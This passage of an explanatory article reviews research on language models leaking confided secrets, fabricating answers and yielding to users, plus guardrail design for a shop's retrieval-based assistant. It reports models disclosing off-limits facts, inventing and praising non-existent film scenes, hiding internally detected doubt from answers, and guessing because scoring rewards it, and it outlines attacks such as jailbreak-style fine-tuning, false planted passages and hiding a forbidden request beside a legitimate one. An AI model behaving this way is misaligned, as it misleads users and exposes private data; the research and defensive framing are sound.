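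Stricter privacy instructions made GPT-5 disclose fewer off-limits facts, but also fewer of the needed ones. GPT-4o leaked little, but it also shared the smallest proportion of the needed facts. Reasoning before writing worked better, and reduced one Qwen model's violations with almost no loss of needed facts. The researchers suggest that training for helpfulness may cause the leaks, since sharing everything available is one way to be helpful. That would make the leaks a form of over-compliance, but the researchers didn't test this by varying the training.

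GPT-5 supplied the test's labels, which may have favoured it over the other models tested. The automated judge could also have missed leaks, because it counted only facts that a message stated in full. Fairoze and colleagues looked for subtler traces, using one of the CIMemories profiles. They trained a classifier to tell from Claude Opus 4.6's messages whether a particular fact had been in its context. The classifier flagged 64% of the facts that were there and 32% of those that weren't. This signal is weak, but a judge that counted only explicit statements detected 8% of the facts that were there. When the researchers set the classifier to raise as few false alarms as that judge, it detected 14%.

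Training can make models more discreet. *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (Schneier, 2026) highlights a method that reduced inappropriate disclosure without harming task performance, using reinforcement learning on about 700 invented examples. On CIMemories, though, the method helped a small Qwen model only a little. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that the share of off-limits facts disclosed fell from about 26% to 21% with that method, and to under 5% with a newer one. These results all concern single messages. *Loose Lips* (2026) has since extended CIMemories to conversations between two assistants, each with access only to its own user's memories.

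### Training on drunk people's messages

Training can also make language models worse at keeping secrets, according to one study. In September 2026 the University of New South Wales (UNSW) announced that training models on drunken text made them more likely to leak secrets (Mackey-Laws, 2026, *Researchers get AI ‘drunk’ to expose new cyber security risks in chatbots*). The underlying paper, *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities* (Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere, 2026), supports a narrower claim.

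The researchers collected about 64,000 messages from a website of drunken texts and a Reddit forum about drinking. They used most of the messages to fine-tune (further train) four finished models. They then gave the models the 2023 stories about confided secrets and asked them directly whether sharing the secrets would be acceptable.

| Model | Leaked, before | Leaked, after | Wrongly approved sharing, before | Wrongly approved sharing, after |
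|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 96% | 6% | 75% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 57% | 10% | 10% |

Fine-tuning didn't raise the leak rate of any model. Three of the four already leaked at close to the maximum rate, and Mistral's rate fell. Before the training, GPT-4 leaked in every story but nearly always said that sharing was wrong when asked directly. Afterwards it usually said that sharing was fine. A simpler method, telling models to write like a drunk person, raised the leak rate from 80% to 98% for GPT-3.5 and from 69% to 81% for Mistral. The test's results depend heavily on the version and set-up, since an earlier version of GPT-4 leaked in only 22% of stories in 2023. All these models were old by 2026.

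It's also unclear how much the drunkenness mattered. For jailbreaks, Shetty and colleagues compared the drunk messages with ordinary dialogue full of typing errors. The drunk messages made the two Llama models comply with more harmful requests (51% against 40%, and 63% against 50%), but the misspelled dialogue had the larger effect on Mistral (85% against 74%). They report no such comparison for secrets. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to judge what to share. For example, training for helpfulness can lead it to volunteer private details from memory. An operator that fine-tunes a model should therefore test again whether it keeps secrets, even if the new training text looks innocent.

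### Keeping the secret out of the context

A model cannot leak a secret it never receives, and withholding secrets may not make its messages less complete. In one CIMemories experiment, researchers gave GPT-5 the facts it needed for each task, then gradually added facts that were off limits. Privacy violations rose steadily, while the share of needed facts in its messages stayed the same.

The title of *Authorization Before Context* (2026) sums up the rule that designers should decide who may see a piece of information before it enters the context. The shop's search would need access control so that a customer's question never retrieves the staff page. An output filter could then be a second line of defence. A separate program could count complaints and issue the £15 credit, so the model would only have to tell the customer that it was coming. Ordinary software could also hold the keys that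 some developers put in their system prompts.

Some assistants can't work this way. One that manages a person's calendar has to read the calendar, so its designer can at best supply only the entries each task requires. Leaving a fact out may not be enough either, because a model can sometimes infer it from what remains. The shop could remove every customer's date of birth and still leave a gift message that reads "happy 40th". A customer who complains twice about the same order and receives £15 can guess most of the staff page without asking the assistant anything.

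## Experiments on fabricated answers, with and without documents

Fabrications are harder to count than leaked secrets. A researcher who knows the secret can look for it in the reply, but to count a fabrication, somebody has to establish that a statement is false or that the model had no basis for it. Researchers make this easier by choosing their questions carefully.

### Four kinds of question

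The simplest tests use questions with known answers, such as a person's date of birth. These tests are easy to mark, and they show how many facts a model has learned and how often it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. They can't show whether a wrong answer was a guess or a mistake learned from the training text.

Other tests use questions about things that don't exist. A customer might ask the kitchenware shop about a kettle that nobody has ever made. Any description of the kettle is invented, so the marker needs no expert knowledge. The difficulty is being sure that the kettle doesn't exist.

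A false-premise question concerns something real but assumes something untrue about it, such as "Why did you stop selling toasters?" when the shop still sells them. "I don't know" is a poor reply because it doesn't correct the mistake. These questions come closest to measuring gullibility, since the model has to contradict the user to answer correctly.

Finally, some questions are impossible for the model to answer. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. Such questions show whether a model notices that information is missing. A test also needs answerable questions, or a model that refused everything would get full marks.

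The toaster question is mainly of this last kind.

### Why one number is not enough

Suppose two imaginary models each answer the same 100 questions with known answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Abstained | 10 | 50 |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 60 | 45 |
| Score with one point off for each error | 30 | 40 |

Model A is more accurate, but Model B scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 0.6 points. Reporting only accuracy would hide A's 30 wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring is one reason models keep guessing. Reporting only the error rate would also be misleading, because a model that never answered would have an error rate of zero.

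"Error rate" can also mean several things. Model A is wrong on 30% of all the questions, 33% of the questions it answers and 75% of the questions it doesn't get right. For Model B, the figures are 5%, 10% and 9%. A reader who sees only the 75% could easily think that three-quarters of A's answers are false, when two-thirds of them are true.

### How often current models guess

The 75% figure is what the testing company Artificial Analysis calls a *hallucination rate*. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the company's test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software. The models had no documents or search tools. The researchers told them to answer only if confident, because abstaining was better than being wrong. Another model marked each reply as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted, and the overall score was:

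score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

This score takes one point off for each error. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, and a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the best accuracy, at 39%, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right.

Scores have since risen a great deal. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the test with a harder version, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public. Most models score lower on the new version, so comparing its scores directly with those from 2025 would understate the improvement. The table combines the leading results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

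| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 4.5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | about 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly than the other three models, but when it lacks an answer it still guesses more often than it abstains. Gemini 4 Argon hardly ever guesses. The choice between them depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With 3 points off for each error, they would score about the same, with Fable at 43 and Argon at 42. With 9 points off, Fable would score about −29 and Argon about 29. The calculation is based on the models behaving the same under a heavier penalty. Fable might well abstain more if the question stated the penalty, as the models did in Kalai's experiment.

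Even a score that penalises errors can make very different models look alike. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra on the older version of the test. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and Argon 50%, but Astra's hallucination rate was 51% and Argon's was 15%.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

All the questions in that test have answers. To find out what models do when a question has none, Kirichenko and colleagues, most of them at Meta, gathered 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had false premises, missing details or unclear intent. Others asked about matters of opinion, things nobody knows, or facts that had changed since the model's training. The researchers measured how often 20 models abstained when they should have. Asking for more information or pointing out the problem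 with the question also counted as abstaining.

Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones, and results varied much more with the type of question. Models were nearly perfect on one set of well-known mysteries but almost never abstained on a set of medical cases with missing details. When they did abstain, they were usually right to.

Kirichenko and colleagues found, surprisingly, that training models to reason made them abstain less. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training usually helps most. When the researchers deleted the facts needed to solve a problem, the reasoning models often made up replacements and solved the resulting problem instead. Letting a model reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention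 on unanswerable ones stayed the same or got worse.

The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports something similar: reasoning models could detect internally that a problem had no solution but failed to report it.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example replies and then from preferences between replies. It got worse in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program verified as correct. Comparing the same model before and after that stage supports Kalai's argument about incentives, which lacked a comparison of matched models. But the developers didn't also run the stage with a reward for abstaining, so the comparison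 can't show that the scoring caused the drop. Kirichenko and colleagues offer that explanation only as a hypothesis.

The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, and the result on reasoning comes mainly from two pairs of models. Varying how much OpenAI's o1 reasoned gave mixed results. Gemini 4 Carbon, a current model, shows a hint of the same pattern, with a hallucination rate of 4% at medium reasoning and 11% at high. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in unnecessary abstention. A shop could try such a prompt at almost no cost.

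### Scenes that do not exist

A user who confidently remembers something that never happened puts pressure on a model, even without meaning to, while missing details do not. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested this with films and novels in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* They got the idea when ChatGPT described a scene with a reference to Hitler in *Good Will Hunting*, which has no such scene.

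They first tried the same question on 1,000 popular films. After some talk about the film and its characters, the user asked about the scene with the Hitler reference, then insisted that the scene contained an explicit one. On average, 12 models confirmed the reference for 41% of the films after the first question and for 53% by the end. The researchers estimated from scripts and subtitles that only 11.6% of the films contain one. The 53% includes films the models had already confirmed after the first question, so the figure could not fall, but it rose a lot for some models. GPT-5 went from 46% to 68%.

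Claude Opus 4 did much better, confirming a reference in only 9.2% of the films, though a model that denied every scene would have scored better still. If the researchers' estimate is right, Claude Opus 4 must also have failed to confirm at least a fifth of the real references.

The main experiment used statements that the models had written themselves. For each of the 1,000 films and 1,000 novels, a model wrote two true statements and two false ones. It later judged the same statements without being shown its original labels. Finally, a user said that the two false scenes were their favourites. These are the results for films:

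| Model | False scenes accepted |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 64.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 13.3% |
| Grok 4 | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | very few |

DeepSeek and Gemini often praised the user's taste as well. When a user described an invented scene from the Indian film *3 Idiots*, Gemini called it "a fantastic choice" and explained why the scene was so satisfying.

Ignorance explains little of this, because most of the false scenes the models accepted were ones they had also marked as false. They had judged 92–99% of their own statements about films correctly, excluding those they answered with "I don't know". Nobody checked all of the "false" scenes, so some may really have been in the films, but this probably accounts for few of the cases because the five models largely agreed about which statements were false.

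This is the clearest evidence so far that yielding to a user can cause fabrication. The model could identify the scene as false, but described it anyway once a user said they loved it. GPT-5's results suggest that missing knowledge matters too, because it accepted far fewer of its own false scenes than imaginary Hitler references. A passing remark is harder to rule out from memory than a false scene, which may contradict the plot.

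One of the researchers wrote in Stuff that a model may also stick to a falsehood when a user challenges it with facts. The paper's main experiments don't test this, because the user only pushes towards the false scene. The paper also tested only models from 2025 or earlier. Gemini had one of the worst results, but newer Gemini models have since reached the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. That test doesn't put the model under pressure, so it can't show whether Gemini 4 would still praise a scene that doesn't exist.

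### When the documents fall short

A model with a film's script in its context could check whether a scene was in it. Retrieval reduces fabrication, but models still fabricate often. *HalluHard* (2026) tested models in 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, and checked their claims against the sources they cited. Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it.

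Some of these errors come from the search and others from the model. In *Sufficient Context*, a study done largely at Google, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated the two by checking whether the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer the question, a stricter test than relevance. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. A passage saying that Ali lives in Paris is relevant but insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

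Passages count as sufficient if they support some plausible answer. Assigning this label doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a program can do it while an assistant is running. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label passages, and it matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then sorted questions from three datasets by this label and looked at how several models responded.

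Retrieval made the models more accurate overall but less likely to abstain. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages, but on only 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this decline is desirable, since a model should stop abstaining once it has the answer. But when the passages were insufficient, models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any passages at all may make a model more confident.

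The toaster question could go wrong in this way. The search might return the refund rule and a page about overseas delivery, which are both relevant but don't cover gifts sent abroad. The assistant could then use them to invent a convincing policy.

Neither better search nor blocking every answer based on insufficient passages would fix everything, because the models also made mistakes when the passages were sufficient. In a general quiz, blocking would also throw away many good answers, because the leading models still got 35–62% of the questions with insufficient passages right, sometimes from memory and sometimes by luck, as with yes-or-no questions. Blocking would make more sense for the shop, because its assistant has to state the shop's own policy.

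As a compromise, Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and withheld the answers that looked most likely to be wrong. Among the answers still given, the share that were correct rose by 2–10%, with the largest gain on one of the three datasets. Training models on examples that ended in "I don't know" worked less well, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. The models were all from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but the method would work just as well on a current assistant.

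### When the documents are wrong

By this definition, a passage can be sufficient even if it is false. If the shop's manual had a misprint that allowed refunds within 300 days, the page would still be sufficient to answer the kettle question. An assistant that relied on the manual would promise the refund, and an automatic groundedness check would pass the answer.

A test of truth would mark the same reply wrong. Joren and colleagues ran into this problem when their marking system counted some answers as wrong on questions where the source conflicted with the dataset's official answer. A model could lose marks for following its source faithfully.

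According to Joren and colleagues, Xie and colleagues ran a 2024 experiment in which they gave models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. They made some by replacing the correct name in an existing passage with a wrong one, and had a language model write others to support the wrong name. The second method is closer to what an attacker would do, because a new passage can be consistent throughout, while a swapped name may clash with the details around it. Joren and colleagues list the experiment among several that found models easily misled by poor retrieval.

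A model that ignored every passage would pass a test with only false passages, which is the same flaw as in a persuasion test with only bad arguments. Often the passage is right and the model's memory is out of date, as with the questions in *AbstentionBench* about facts that had changed since training. The sum r + v from the persuasion tests can be used here too. In this case, r is the share of correct remembered answers that a model keeps when a passage is wrong, and v is the share of wrong remembered answers that it corrects when a passage is right. A model scores 1 whether it believes every passage or ignores them all.

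The shop's assistant would find this difficult, because it never learned the shop's rules in training and so has nothing to compare the page with. It can still consider where the text came from. It should believe a 60-day refund period if it appears in the manual, but not if it appears only in a customer's review. A misprint in the manual, such as 300 days instead of 30, is harder to catch because the shop told the assistant to trust the manual. The assistant could notice only that 300 days is an odd length for a refund period, or that another page gives 30.

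## Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can check whether the three failures share any mechanisms by studying models whose internals they can read and change. Most have started with fabrication, and a few have then checked whether the parts they found also affect how easily a model gives in.

### Meters and sliders

A model's network is a stack of layers, and each layer contains thousands of units called *neurons*. For every token, a neuron takes in numbers from earlier in the network and produces one number, its *activation*.

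A language model can have several hundred thousand neurons, each of which produces a number called its *activation* when the model runs. A *probe* is a simple program that uses these activations to predict something about the reply, such as whether it will be false. In an *intervention*, researchers change some of the activations while the model is running and see whether the reply changes.

A probe can be accurate without having found a cause. A singer's microphone also picks up the drums, so its meter could show when the drummer is playing, but turning the microphone down would not silence the drums. To show that a neuron affects the reply, researchers have to change the neuron's activity and check whether the reply changes. Even then, pushing that activity far beyond its normal range may distort the whole reply.

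Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen false answer above a randomly chosen true one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### A refusal that a familiar name switches off

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. They worked with *features*, which are patterns of activation that tend to appear with a recognisable subject, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name.

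Researchers asked a language model which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. Some of the model's features favoured naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features seemed to be active by default whenever a user asked something, and an unfamiliar name strengthened them. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

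Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a sport seemingly at random. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes sounded unsure. But boosting the "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

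The same circuit could explain why a model fabricates an answer about a half-familiar name. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, and the model named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. The "known answer" features were active, though less than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model could not supply a correct title. The toaster question might work similarly, since toasters, gifts and returns are all familiar subjects. However, these experiments used people's names, not gaps in a shop's policy.

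Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in two of Google's open Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted something as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They found one pattern that appeared almost only with known names and another almost only with unknown ones. The second appeared for a song called "Turquoise Submarine", for example, but not for "Yellow Submarine".

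Boosting the "unknown" pattern made the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and removing it from the network made refusals much rarer. Boosting the "known" pattern reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The "unknown" pattern also weakened the parts of the network that fetch facts about a name, so it may affect both whether a model answers and what it can recall.

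Ferrando and colleagues found these patterns in base models, but the same patterns also controlled refusals in the finished chat models. This suggests that pretraining produces the patterns and later training puts them to use. The study left out names that fell between known and unknown, so it offers less evidence about half-familiar names.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured the gap between recognising a name and knowing the facts in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. It asked the models about famous, obscure and invented people and cities. Simple measures of a model's activations, taken before it had written a word, separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly (AUROC of 0.95 or higher). These measures worked about as well on the smallest model as on the largest. But when the models were asked about 42 famous athletes and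 graded strictly, the smallest got none of the athletes fully right and the largest got 19.

The signal also had almost no effect on whether these models declined to answer. In 2,520 responses about athletes, two-thirds of whom were obscure or invented, the models declined twice and hedged once. A developer can't assume that a model will admit ignorance just because a probe can detect it.

### A push to answer and a late correction

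Names are a special case, since a retrieval-based assistant more often fails because a passage lacks the answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this situation in ten open models from five families. They used questions that nobody can answer, passages that didn't contain the answer, and sets of documents with a necessary one removed. Just before the model wrote its first token, they calculated:

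margin = score of the best token that starts an answer − score of the best token that starts an abstention

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. Across the models, the margin was positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for a small Gemma model.

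The researchers then worked out how much each part of the network added to the margin. The push to answer built up through roughly the first 80% of the layers, even on questions the model ended up declining. The parts that favoured abstaining mostly acted later and were often too weak to reverse it. Moderately amplifying these parts cut unsupported answers by about 10 percentage points but raised unnecessary abstentions by nearly as much.

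In these ten models, the push to answer came first, whereas in Anthropic's account the model refuses by default unless it recognizes the name. The difference could come from the models, the questions or the methods, so Anthropic's account may describe Claude 3.5 Haiku better than language models in general.

The models' activations contained enough information for better decisions. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small program to read the parts they had identified and decide whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the margin alone, and cut unnecessary abstentions from 32% to 13%.

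Either account could be true even if the model isn't trying to please anyone. A push to answer would be enough to make the assistant produce a gift policy, but it wouldn't explain why the assistant dropped a correct answer about the kettle.

### Finding the H-Neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a link between fabricating answers and giving in to users. They accept that models guess because guessing is rewarded, but they see guessing as one form of over-compliance. On this view, the model answers because the user expects it to, even when it has no true answer. If so, the neurons involved in fabrication should also affect whether a model gives in to a user.

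To find those neurons, the researchers asked six open models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining to answer.

They then gave every neuron a contribution score for each token:

contribution = size of the neuron's own output / size of its layer's total output

This score measures how much a component of the network contributes to the output. A component can be very active but have little effect on the output. The researchers averaged the scores over the tokens that stated the answer, and separately over the rest of the reply.

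Next, they trained a classifier to recognise the answer tokens of false replies. It multiplies each neuron's score by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. In training, they penalised it for the total size of its weights:

loss = prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The w's are the weights, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Under a heavy penalty, the classifier does best by setting nearly all the weights to zero and keeping only the most useful neurons. The *H-Neurons* are those with positive weights, meaning their activity pointed to a false answer. They made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of the neurons in each model.

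The table shows how accurately the classifiers detected false answers. The trivia and biomedical tests had equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would score 50%. For questions about invented things, the table also gives the results of classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical | Invented things | Invented things, random neurons |
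|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% | 75.5% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% | 69.5% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% | 71.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 66.0% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 74.3% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

A classifier trained only on trivia therefore also worked on medicine and, for five of the six models, on things that don't exist. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where random neurons did better. Mistral 7B's 91.1% is less impressive than it looks, because random neurons scored 80.9%.

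A simpler explanation for some of this success is that the classifier may have picked neurons that respond to unfamiliar subjects, since questions that a model always gets wrong are probably more obscure than those it always gets right. A better comparison would use questions that a model sometimes answers falsely and sometimes declines to answer, so that the subject is the same in both cases.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) found in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* that such classifiers didn't transfer well to more distant tasks. Across five small models, AUROC averaged 0.783 on the kind of task a classifier was trained on and 0.563 on other kinds. But the tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news and finding security flaws in code, where wrong answers aren't much like invented facts. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a universal error detector than against a shared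 signal for fabrication.

### Turning the neurons up

To test the over-compliance hypothesis, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by a factor between 0 and 3, where 0 silences the neurons and 1 leaves them unchanged. They then measured four behaviours: answering questions with false premises, accepting false information in a supplied passage, dropping a correct answer when the user doubted it, and helping with harmful requests.

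All four generally became more common as the factor rose, and they increased faster in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. This is the most direct evidence that fabrication and yielding have something in common, because the researchers chose the neurons using only trivia answers, with no user pressuring the model.

The increases weren't always smooth. At intermediate settings, some models complied less with false premises and harmful requests. Gemma 3 4B gave in to a doubtful user more often at first, then less often as the amplification factor rose further. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push a network into states it never reaches in normal use.

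Amplifying H-Neurons may simply damage the model. To reject a false premise or a harmful request, a model has to notice that something is wrong, and a damaged model might miss it even if it has no greater tendency to please. The researchers compared H-Neurons with random neurons as detectors of false answers, but they describe no such comparison for the scaling experiment.

Like the persuasion tests that used only bad arguments, these four tests can't show whether a model with its H-Neurons turned down would still accept a valid correction. The test with false passages is especially hard to interpret because the model is asked to answer from the passage, just as a shop's assistant is supposed to answer from the manual. If silencing these neurons made a model less likely to follow its passages, the shop's assistant might invent fewer policies but also use the real ones less reliably.

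The researchers also looked at when the neurons acquire their role. Classifiers trained on the finished models also detected false answers in the corresponding base models, and later training changed the H-Neurons less than other neurons in most models. So training on approval, the usual explanation for sycophancy, probably didn't create the H-Neurons, though it could have changed how much they affect a reply to an unhappy customer.

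### What happened when others tried it

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection worked again. For Gemma, AUROC was 0.811 on trivia and 0.974 on biomedical questions, but only 0.628 on a set of questions from web searches.

The choice of neurons was much less reliable. Across the three sets of questions, the method selected 22 neurons in Gemma, and 19 of them had at least one close substitute, an unselected neuron whose activity rose and fell with theirs. Because the method is designed to select as few neurons as possible, it will keep one neuron from a group of similar ones and drop the rest, and a small change in the data could make it keep a different one.

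That is roughly what happened when the researchers repeated the selection on resampled data. Two selections shared, on average, 45–69% of the neurons that appeared in either one, depending on the question set. No neuron was selected for all three sets. The H-Neurons are therefore better understood as a sample from a larger group of neurons that carry similar information.

Cavus and colleagues also silenced the selected neurons. This lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2% and the medical model's accuracy on biomedical questions by 0.9 percentage points. Both changes were statistically significant, and the researchers take them as support for a causal role.

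The comparison with random neurons makes that support look weaker. The researchers list accuracies of 48.2% and 50.4% for random neurons from the same layers. If they silenced these neurons too, the result in Gemma was a drop more than half as large as the one from silencing the selected neurons, and in the medical model accuracy changed twice as much as it did with the selected neurons, in the opposite direction.

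The drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because silencing H-Neurons could lower accuracy even if they do cause fabrication. The marking rule counted every refusal as wrong, so accuracy would fall if the model became more truthful by saying "I don't know" instead of making lucky guesses. It would also fall if silencing the neurons damaged the model's general ability, which the researchers say they did not rule out. Vaddi and Vaddi silenced and amplified similar neurons in three models, and the rate of wrong answers changed by less than one percentage point.

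Neither study directly contradicts the over-compliance result, because both measured whether answers were right and did not test false premises, misleading passages, user pushback or harmful requests. A neuron could have little effect on trivia answers and still affect how a model responds to a user who pushes back.

A personal project did test some of those behaviours. Hugo Nguyen's *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons* describes a replication on Gemma 3 4B that confirmed an effect on over-compliance but found flaws in how it had been measured. *Progress*, an early report from the project, includes controls and describes effects in the same direction on false premises, misleading passages and harmful requests.

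Gao and colleagues had stopped replies to harmful requests at 256 tokens. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, amplifying the neurons changed the style of the model's compliance but no longer changed how often it complied. The shorter limit could cut off a reply that begins with a long apology before it reaches anything harmful, so a model that merely stopped apologising would seem more compliant. The project's summary, *Current results*, concludes that the neurons are not "a clean obedience dial". The summary covers only one small model, but it suggests that the result on harmful requests is the weakest of the four.

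### The missing test

Together, these experiments support the idea that fabrication and yielding share a tendency in some open models, but they don't show where in the network it lies. None of the experiments gave a model a secret to keep, so they don't test whether the same tendency makes models give away secrets.

Researchers could use existing methods to test whether over-compliance lies behind all three failures. They could give an open model the invented personal facts from *CIMemories*, turn its H-Neurons up and down, and count how many off-limits facts and how many needed ones appear in its messages. Scaling a random group of neurons by the same amount would show how much of any change came from disturbing the network. If over-compliance is the shared cause, turning the H-Neurons down should reduce the leaks while leaving the needed facts in place. If the model became harder to argue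 with but leaked just as much, the leaks would need a separate explanation from its tendency to give in to arguments.

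## How guardrails work in a retrieval-based assistant

The shop can't retrain its assistant's model or turn down any of the model's neurons, but it can put checks and restrictions around the model. *Guardrail Types*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for its guardrail software, lists five places for them: the user's message, the passages the search returns, the course of the conversation, the model's calls to other software, and the answer. The shop can also restrict the document store before anyone asks a question.

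Suppose a customer bought a kettle 12 days ago and doesn't like the colour. They ask whether they can return it, who pays the postage and how soon they will get their money back, and they include their card number to speed things up. The manual allows refunds within 30 days and requires customers to pay the return postage unless the item is faulty, but it doesn't cover how long a refund takes. This is an ordinary, honest question, but it goes through the same guardrails as the attacks, and most of those guardrails could get it wrong.

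### Before the question arrives

As the experiments on secrets suggested, the surest way to protect the staff page is to keep it out of the model's context. The shop can remove the page from the document store or, if employees use the same assistant, have the search skip it for customers.

This can fail when labels are missing. Engineers usually split long documents into short chunks before storing them, as *RAGOps* (2025) describes, so a "staff only" label on a page has to carry over to every chunk. An old copy of the manual in another folder may have no label at all. Removing too much is also a problem. If the postage rule is on the same page as the £15 credit, hiding that page hides the rule too, and the assistant may make one up.

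Customer records need similar limits. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) discusses a support chatbot for a furniture shop. It suggests that the software restrict each session to one customer's data, so that no prompt can retrieve another customer's orders. It also assumes that the chatbot's document store contains no product reviews, because strangers could plant instructions in them. Without reviews, though, the kitchenware shop's assistant couldn't answer questions such as whether a kettle is noisy.

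### Checking the question

Before a question reaches the model or the logs, a program can look for personal data in it and mask what it finds. Card numbers are easy to find because they follow a pattern. *EffGen* (2026), a toolkit for building agents on small models, looks for them with the Luhn checksum. Starting from the right, the program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. For a valid card number, the total is a multiple of 10.

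One in ten random strings of digits also passes this test. If the shop's courier used random 16-digit parcel numbers, the filter would mask about a tenth of them, and customers with those numbers would have trouble asking where their parcels were. The filter would also miss a card number written out in words.

Next, a classifier can look for manipulation. Developers train it on examples of attacks and ordinary messages. It then scores each new message, and the software blocks any that score above a threshold. This guards against yielding and attempts to extract secrets. It works best on messages that look like attacks, so it would probably let through a plea about ten years of loyal custom. It might also block a customer who innocently asks the assistant to ignore their last message. A list of banned phrases is cruder, and David C warns against relying on one because attackers can rephrase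 a request in endless ways.

The software can also route each question by its intent, for example sending questions about returns to the manual and questions about deliveries to the order system. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes an assistant for university policies whose router recognises prohibited kinds of question and sends a fixed refusal before any search. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a simple yes-or-no classifier makes one decision about the whole message, so an attacker can get a forbidden request through by putting it next to a legitimate one.

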